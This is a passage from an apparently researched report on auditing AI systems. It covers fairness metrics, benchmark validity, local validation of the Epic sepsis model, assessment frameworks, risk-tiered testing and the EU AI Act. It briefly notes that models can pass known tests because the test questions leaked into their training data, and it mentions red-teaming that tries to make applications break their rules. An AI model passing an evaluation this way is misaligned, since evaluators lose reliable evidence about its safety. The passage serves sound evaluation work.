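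Approximate equality is easier to achieve. According to *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), many models can satisfy all three criteria within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova's relation allows for this. At the Florida base rates, if PPV is 72.5% for black defendants and 67.5% for white defendants, and the FNRs are 32.5% and 27.5%, the false positive rates are about 27% and 22%. All three measures are then within five percentage points. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the same PPVs and FNRs give false positive rates of about 26% and 15%, which are outside that margin. These calculations don't show whether anyone could build such a model from real data.

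*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that allowing a margin has limits for a closely related set of fairness criteria. As the margin shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The impossibility result is therefore decisive against a checklist that demands exact equality, but weaker against one with tolerances. Someone must still decide how wide the tolerances should be, and a five-point gap matters more in jail decisions than in film recommendations.

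### Tests that measure something else

Even an agreed criterion is useful only if the test measures it. Researchers call this construct validity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring example in which Sariola and colleagues resampled data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study revealed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

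The problem also affects benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, then compared how they ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. But safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly in their rankings. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

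The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. If a checklist asks for "a satisfactory score on a recognised bias benchmark", a vendor could meet it by switching to a model that reasons better, even if the new model treats applicants no more fairly.

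Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, because the two may use different and equally reasonable ideas of bias. But if a checklist item is labelled only "bias", the reader still can't tell which idea the vendor tested.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About a fifth of the papers did not define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some flaws are easy to miss. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence about performance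 with harder numbers.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on these findings to call many benchmarks "largely useless". This goes too far, since a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still contain a valid test. The problem is also not clearly a reason to prefer local tests to universal ones. A hospital that writes its own test can mismeasure safety just as easily, and fewer people will check its work. Local testers do have the advantage that they can use the real task, whereas fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Like Selbst and colleagues, Bean and colleagues propose a checklist as the remedy. Its items include defining the phenomenon and checking whether the answer format affects the score.

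### Compliance on paper

The best-known account of how audits become empty is *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, on the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can rarely observe good teaching or medical care directly, so they examine an organisation's records and internal controls. The organisation learns to produce records that auditors can check. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". They comfort outsiders, while the real work may carry on as before or shift towards whatever the auditors count.

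Power's account is hard to refute because it fits both an audit that changes nothing and one that changes too much. But it does give evaluators a pattern to look for, in which paperwork improves while outcomes stay the same, as happened with surgical checklists in Ontario. For AI, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note a further problem in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. Once a test is known, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then pass without having the ability or safety property that the test was supposed to detect.

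Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, consulted 48 practitioners who would have to fill in such lists, including engineers, product managers and designers from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they ran two rounds of workshops in which participants marked up a draft fairness checklist, said which items would be hard to do, and reacted to storyboards of how a team might use it.

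Most of the companies had no regular process for fairness. An engineer might happen to spot a problem and talk to a colleague about it. Those who raised concerns risked a reputation for slowing everyone down, and one participant called themselves "the annoying squeaky wheel". Many liked the idea of a checklist because it would give them an official reason to raise the subject.

Participants thought a checklist would work only under certain conditions. Teams would need to reach each item at a point where they already paused, such as a design review, have guidance on how to carry it out, and adapt the list to their product. Above all, managers had to care about the result. One participant had seen accessibility checks go from something teams ignored when shipping a product to something that could stop the release.

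Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study expected a checklist to become meaningless if the company treated it as a compliance exercise. One recalled that people had ticked off a security checklist and assumed they were safe: "And they were not good." Another thought that any item with a number to reach would be easy to game, and a third said that product managers had incentives to look as if they had done the right thing. Madaio and colleagues left pass marks out of their list for this reason. They wrote items that have teams "scrutinize" a plan for possible harms or define their own fairness criteria.

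The study is good evidence about what practitioners want and fear, but much weaker evidence about what works, because nobody compared products built with the checklist to products built without it. Madaio and colleagues also designed their checklist to start conversations inside a team. An outside auditor could confirm that a conversation took place, but would struggle to judge its quality.

### The trouble with tailoring

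Defenders of common criteria can accept much of this but still object that tailoring has its own dangers. The worst is that an auditee may choose a test it knows it will pass. In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), changing only the evaluation produced vastly different fairness scores for the same model, which predicted public health coverage for vulnerable people. A dishonest company could try several reasonable-looking evaluations and report the most flattering one.

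The proposed safeguard is a "multiverse analysis", in which evaluators list the decisions they would normally make without comment, run the evaluation with every combination, and look at the full spread of scores. For the résumé tool, those decisions might include whether to count applicants who withdrew and whether to combine several job types. The result is robust if the impact ratio stays above 0.8 in nearly every version, but if it does so in only one of thirty, readers should ask why the vendor chose that version.

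Tailoring also gives up much of the comparability and economy of shared standards. Kim and colleagues accept that a one-off assessment may find the same faults as a standard one, but argue that it does not help organisations build up shared good practice. Small companies may also have few existing processes to build on, as some of the startup employees in the 2020 checklist study had no formal process for any part of software development.

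Kim and colleagues tried to show that a standard procedure can still find local problems. They used the same interview questions and scoring rubric on two very different systems: a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They report that the framework revealed issues specific to each. This evidence is encouraging but early, because the researchers applied their own framework and the only outside check was six expert interviews.

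Even a willing company may not know how to tailor a checklist. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the 2020 fairness list to their own work. Nearly all of them were unsure who should be responsible. Most expected a product or project manager to do it, few mentioned bringing in outside subject experts, and some doubted that their data scientists had the training. One participant said the list was designed for people "engaging in good faith" and did not know how to make an organisation do that. Arguing over which items to keep did help colleagues notice possible harms and agree on what they meant by fairness.

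### Who chooses the criteria

Even after both sides accept a common procedure with local criteria, they disagree about who should choose those criteria and whether the choice should be public.

The auditee knows the system best, but it has the most to gain from an easy test. A legislature has more authority and no product to sell, but it can also choose a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says that New York City's hiring law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. Laws are also slow to revise. Manheim and colleagues would prefer a standing board that keeps audit standards up to date, as other industries do. They point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to make images. They acknowledge the risk of industry capture, which they recognise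 from the regulation of medicines.

Another option is to ask the public. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday situations in which AI agents acted differently depending on the race, gender or politics of the person they were playing. In the study, 500 American adults compared pairs of situations, drawn from 306 of these, and chose which one in each pair more urgently needed review. They cared more about high stakes, as in health, and about situations that affect many people than about the size of the gap between groups, which an impact ratio measures.

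That is a useful correction to experts who look only at ratios, but the participants could also overlook bias. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic. People who share a stereotype may not notice it, so they should probably not choose the criteria alone.

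No candidate is good enough to trust without scrutiny, so publication is important. If an auditee has to publish its criteria and reasons before the auditor calculates any results, it has much less chance to look for a flattering test, and applicants or rival vendors can object while there is still time to change it. The test materials can remain secret. For example, an employer could announce that it will count interviews and require an impact ratio of at least 0.8, while the auditor keeps the test résumés private.

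## Testing a system in the place where it is used

A buyer still has to find out whether a system meets published criteria in the hospital, office or agency that will use it. The vendor's figures come from patients or applicants elsewhere, handled under different procedures. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how much these differences matter, because hospitals keep detailed records and soon learn which patients fell ill.

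### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used the records to identify the patients who had developed sepsis (2,552, or 7%) and looked at the scores the model had given them beforehand. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient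 who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had also spotted many of these patients themselves, and the model flagged just 183 people with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

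Much of the gap probably comes from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built a model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is less useful to a doctor who hasn't noticed it yet. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false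 alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC.

One hospital's result can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the place. A later study of nine hospitals in one network is more helpful. It found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The nine AUCs ran from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the model scored 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance.

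Vendors' figures are sometimes accurate. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of several Epic models and found that three, including the sepsis model, performed worse than the company had reported. But Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, scored 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80. Without outside tests, a hospital buying the sepsis model and the deterioration index would have struggled to tell which figure to trust.

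Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at all four. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

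The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between hospitals, with a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, even though the software was the same and the code had no error.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. Some may have good reason to, since the first version scored 0.84 at one of the four sites. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these organisations have checked how well it works for them.

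### What a local test involves

A hospital that wanted to check a sepsis model properly would go through roughly six steps.

1. Describe the task and the people. The hospital writes down which patients the model will score, who will receive the alerts and what they should do next. A specialist nurse who reviews a list once a shift can tolerate more false alarms than a ward doctor who has to stop work for each one.
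2. Look for ways it could fail here. The model might miss cases, alert after a doctor has already acted, or alert so often that staff stop looking. Some failures depend on local routine. Epic's second version gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients already met the criteria for sepsis in that gap.
3. Choose measures that match those failures. A nurse can't tell from an AUC how many alerts to expect. More useful measures include the share of cases caught before a doctor acts and the number of alerts per real case, each broken down by patient group.
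4. Gather local data. Ideally the model runs silently, scoring current patients without showing staff the results. Once staff can see alerts, the alerts may change the care they give. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run the new version silently because their hospitals relied on sepsis alerts. They warn that alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, and so made the model look more accurate.
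5. Test it with its users. A few wards start receiving alerts, and the hospital watches whether nurses respond, how quickly, and what other work they put off. Accurate alerts do no good if staff ignore them.
6. Monitor it. Patients, staff and software change, so the hospital repeats the measurements and decides in advance what result would make it switch the model off.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats the last step as a statistical problem. It proposes that auditors set a limit, such as a maximum gap between groups, and keep estimating the risk that the system currently exceeds it. This is difficult because the true outcome may arrive late or never. For example, an employer doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

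*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, argues that hospitals should repeatedly test AI models locally instead of relying on one study done elsewhere.

### How many hospitals do it

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 American hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

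These percentages appear to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey and found that 73% had tested at least a few models for bias in 2023. They also found improvement in 2024, when 71% of hospitals using predictive AI tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 57% did so for bias, and 58% monitored most or all of them after launch.

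The survey can't show how good the tests were. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited replied, and 21% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether their hospital tested for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question also covers tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a network could test a model on its pooled records and every member hospital could answer yes. In the nine-hospital sepsis study, such a test could have hidden that the model was nearly useless at two of the hospitals.

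Hospitals tested more often if they built their own models rather than buying them, had high margins, or belonged to larger hospital systems (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may skip testing because it costs money, they lack technical staff, they underestimate the harm, or they think nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

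The testing workload is also growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, for an average of about nine of the survey's 16 listed purposes. The most common purpose was writing up notes from recorded consultations. Somebody has to read the notes to test this use, because comparing a score with an outcome isn't enough.

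### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Most organisations have no research team to design a local test. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University offer a four-part procedure that outside assessors can take from one organisation to another.

The first is a responsibility matrix. It covers six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Each cell gives one role's level of responsibility at one stage of the project, from deciding whether AI would help, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. The assessor identifies a specific person for each role and uses the matrix to decide what to ask them.

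The second part is an interview protocol with questions for each role. Assessors also collect data, code, models and documents, so they don't have to rely on what people remember.

The third is a maturity matrix, a rubric with four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. It grades each topic separately for process and outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how staff do the task today, and industry-leading if it did and has approval for how the system will fit in. The outcome is lagging if the old way of working was better in every relevant respect. A team that planned carefully can therefore score well on process and still get a low outcome grade because the tool doesn't fit.

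The last part is a report template. It gives the whole system one of four grades:

- inadequate access to perform the evaluation
- adequate access, but below baseline industry expectations
- baseline met, but no evidence of best practice
- best practice met

The report also recommends improvements, taken from the next level up in the rubric. The first grade is a good idea because it keeps a company that withholds its records from passing by default.

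Kim and colleagues assessed the private firm's document-tagging tool after the firm had abandoned it. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the people meant to use it, and a designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for", which an accuracy test would not have revealed.

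Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people at the public agency about the housing tool, which was still in testing. One future user wanted to know how the model would affect people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so knowledge about it had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessment is most valuable early, while people still remember their decisions and changes are easy to make.

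The six outside experts saw the framework in a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. But one thought it was too high-level, another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

The trials uncovered real problems, but they can't show that the grades are accurate, because Kim and colleagues collected no data on outcomes such as model performance. This also left half of the rubric largely untested. They interviewed nobody seeking housing, and one of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions. The experts judged a method they had not used, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and referrals. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence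 as exploratory.

The rubric also gives every topic equal weight, whatever the system does. Poor monitoring matters far more in a tool that allocates housing than in one that tags documents, so an assessor would need to judge separately how much weight each topic deserves.

### Testing applications built on language models

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to test applications built on language models rather than the models themselves. An application may draw on company databases and other software, so it can fail even when the model works well. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside organisation had to run technical tests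 on the whole application.

According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This makes local testing hard to automate cheaply. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the effort at "hundreds of hours" and more than 100 participants. The pilot led to a voluntary starter kit for testing and, in July 2025, to a Global AI Assurance Sandbox that continues to match companies with testers. The sandbox's aims include informing standards and supporting a market for assurance, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Other testers can learn how to work from the pilot's 17 case studies, but without a comparison group the studies can't show whether tested applications harm fewer people.

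In the United States, NIST is developing test methods through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. The programme combines three kinds of testing. In model testing, NIST puts a fixed set of questions to an application to confirm what it can do. In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

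Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were planning a meal, planning a trip, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. These were harmless substitutes for tasks with more serious risks. Plot spoilers, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst:

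| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST cautions against comparing one application with another, but the differences within each row are informative. The meal planner did worst on the fixed questions and best with ordinary users, while the television guide did the reverse. A buyer who saw only the fixed-question results would have worried too much about the meal planner and too little about the television guide.

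Scoring conversations is also difficult. In 111 of 741 judgements made before NIST calibrated the ratings, its annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules. ARIA's field tests are only partly local, because NIST set the tasks and ran them in its own test environment. NIST does not intend ARIA as a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

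### The limits of local testing

The places that most need a local test often lack the staff and data to run one. A rural hospital with fewer than 25 beds may serve patients quite unlike those in the vendor's data, but have no data scientist and too few sepsis cases to measure accuracy precisely. If regulators required a full study from every buyer, small hospitals might give up useful tools or sign a form falsely stating that they had done the study.

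One answer is to share the method and keep the data local. Nigam Shah of Stanford, quoted by Stanford HAI, points out that vendors make more money by training a model once and selling it many times. He wants hospitals to insist on shareable procedures, or "recipes", for training and testing models on their own patients. Epic's second sepsis model partly works this way, but no site in the four-site study ran the model without local adjustment, so the study can't show how much the adjustment helped.

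Results from one place are still somewhat useful in another. A cancer centre could have guessed from the nine-hospital study that the first sepsis model would do badly on its own patients. Hospitals could use pooled studies to decide which models need a full local test and which need only a quick check of the threshold and the number of alerts.

Local testers also have to choose what counts as success, and that choice can affect the results as much as the place does. At Michigan, the second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.82 when Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each hospital visit as a whole. When they judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was 0.75, and the share of cases caught at the same alert threshold fell from 60% to 25%.

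None of these studies measured whether local testing reduces harm. Even the four-site study did not examine deaths. Kim and colleagues say a real test of their framework would be a randomised study over several years, in which organisations act on the findings and assessors return to see whether the systems have improved.

For sepsis, researchers could recruit hospitals that were about to adopt a model and randomly choose half to receive money and staff to test it locally first. The rest would adopt it in the usual way. Researchers would compare the two groups' deaths from sepsis, how long patients waited for antibiotics, and how many people received antibiotics they didn't need. Reviewers who could not see the model's alerts would have to decide who had sepsis, because the alerts could influence their judgment. The study should also record whether each hospital changed the threshold, retrained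 the model or dropped it after testing. If deaths did not fall, researchers would know whether the tests had missed the problems or the hospitals had ignored the results.

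## Setting the depth of scrutiny by the level of risk

Most hospitals and employers can't afford a full local test of every AI system, and much of the money would go on systems that can do little harm. Engineers, bank supervisors and drug regulators have all handled this problem in roughly the same way. They rate what could go wrong, then use the rating to decide how much evidence to collect, how independent the assessor must be and how often to repeat the check.

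### Levels in engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a band of permitted failure rates. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives one set of bands for systems that act only in an emergency and another for systems that work more or less continuously.

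| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose a level by comparing how often the danger arises with how often an accident would be acceptable. Suppose the reactor reaches a dangerous pressure about once in ten years, and its owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3. A higher level also calls for a more independent assessor. Someone from outside the project may be enough at level 1, but level 4 needs a separate organisation.

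ABB, an engineering company that sells such systems, lists two conditions for earning a level besides a low failure rate: hardware that can tolerate faults, and "systematic capability", which depends on how engineers designed and built the system. The second condition is needed because safety integrity covers software faults as well as random hardware failures (IEC, 2022). Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out, but a programming error is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise.

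Aviation regulators grade software by what a failure could do to the aircraft, without assigning the software a failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, has levels from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A level A project must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives, two of them with an independent check, and level E has none. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome.

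### Ratings for models

Bank supervisors apply the same idea to the models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. In April 2026 the US agencies replaced their guidance from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure (how much business depends on its output). The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. A material model needs rigorous testing and "effective challenge", criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

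The agencies recognise that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, and that even an accurate model is risky if someone misuses it. But their guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank will therefore find detailed advice on an ordinary credit model, but must rely on its own risk management for an agent that talks to its customers.

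The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit method for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft, has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and scope in answering it.
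3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk in step 3 combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company wants a model to choose which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that occasionally causes a dangerous reaction. The consequence is high because a wrong answer could kill someone. If the model decides alone, its influence is high too. If a doctor also examines each participant, the model's influence falls, which lowers the risk even though the model hasn't changed.

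The FDA took these concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. It wants stricter tests, greater accuracy, more documentation and closer FDA oversight as the rating rises. The draft does not cover AI that only helps with office work, such as writing up an application.

### One model in three places

Suppose three organisations license the same language model. An engineering firm uses it to tag old project reports by subject, an employer to rank job applicants, and a hospital to sort patients arriving at its emergency department. The FDA's two factors apply just as well outside medicine, and an assessor could combine them in a grid like this one:

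| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low influence | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Medium influence | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High influence | Low risk | High risk | High risk |

At the engineering firm, nobody checks the tags, so the model's influence is high. But if a tag is wrong, someone spends a few minutes searching, so the overall risk is low. An employee can check a sample of tags before launch and another whenever the model changes.

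The employer receives 1,000 applications and its recruiters open only the 50 that the model ranks highest, so the model's influence is again high. A mistake can keep a good applicant from getting a job, which is a medium consequence on this scale, so the risk is high on the grid. The employer should find out whether the rankings predict good work and how they affect different groups. Someone outside both the vendor and the recruitment team should review the evidence, and repeat the review when the vendor updates the model or the employer starts using it for another kind of job.

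At the hospital, the model reads the receptionist's notes and ranks patients by urgency, and a nurse sees them in that order. If the model ranks a patient with a heart attack too low, that patient could wait for hours, so the consequence is high. The nurse can change the order, so the model's influence is medium. Together, these ratings make the risk high, so the hospital needs a silent trial on its own patients, an outside assessor and continuous monitoring.

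The hospital could lower the rating by having the nurse assess everyone first and using the model only to flag disagreements. The risk rating on the grid would then be medium, but only if nurses trust their own judgement over the model's. The hospital can check this by counting how often the nurse overruled the model when the model was wrong. If the nurse did so in only one case out of twenty, the model's influence is high, even if the procedure manual describes it as low.

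Applicant screening and patient triage get the same risk rating but need different evidence, because the employer mainly needs to check for unfair or useless rankings and the hospital for missed emergencies. An assessor can use the rating to decide how closely to examine a system, but still has to work out which failures to look for.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

For failures that a tester can count, simple probability shows how the work grows with the stakes. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the model misses fewer than some fraction p of true emergencies. If the model missed exactly that fraction, it would handle any one emergency correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent emergencies in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants a clean run to be unlikely from a model that bad, so it sets the probability at no more than 5%:

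(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p. The last column below assumes that a clinician needs two minutes to judge each answer.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures | Clinician's time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
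| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 100,000 hours |

A computer can run three million trials, but marking them would take one clinician more than fifty years of full-time work. Even the smaller sample sizes are sufficient only if no trial fails. Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 1-in-100 claim from 299 to 473. To make that claim separately for each of six patient groups, the hospital needs 299 trials without a failure in each group, or 1,794 in all.

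This kind of testing cannot practically show that a system meets the highest engineering levels. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, the threshold for level 4, engineers would have to run it for about 300 million hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years, or 34 years with a thousand copies running at once. Engineers rely instead on analysing the design and keeping it simple. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends simple over complex technology for this kind of protection, and accepts no claim below one dangerous failure per billion hours.

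The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten patient histories are much closer to ten independent trials than to three thousand. Now suppose that every test case is in English, but 5% of the hospital's patients describe their symptoms in another language, and the model misses a tenth of the emergencies among them. The model could pass all 2,995 trials, which would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even though it misses at least 1 in 200 emergencies. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation among cases like those tested, not for the possibility that the hospital chose the wrong cases.

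General-purpose systems make realistic sampling harder. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and software developers use the same models in very different ways, so an average across all users may describe neither group. A tester also can't count some harms, such as bias in hiring, as failures one case at a time.

### Who assesses what under the EU AI Act

The European Union has written risk tiers into law. The AI Act bans a few practices, including, since a 2026 amendment, systems for making fake intimate images of real people without their consent. AI counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, is also classed as high-risk. Lighter duties apply to some other systems; a chatbot, for instance, must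 make clear that it is a machine. The Act requires no assessment for most AI.

A high-risk rating does not always bring in an outsider. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the Act's rules on conformity assessment, sets out three routes:

- For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses itself, which the Act calls internal control.
- For biometric systems, the provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.
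- For regulated products, the provider follows the product's existing procedure, which may or may not involve a notified body.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the requirements for internal control, under which a provider can put a product on sale without outside review. The provider must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and check that its development process matches that documentation.

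The engineering firm's tagging tool therefore needs no assessment, and the company that sells the screening tool assesses itself. Emergency triage is also on the Annex III list, but triage software may count as a medical device too. Where both sets of rules apply, the medical device procedure takes priority, and for many devices it involves a notified body.

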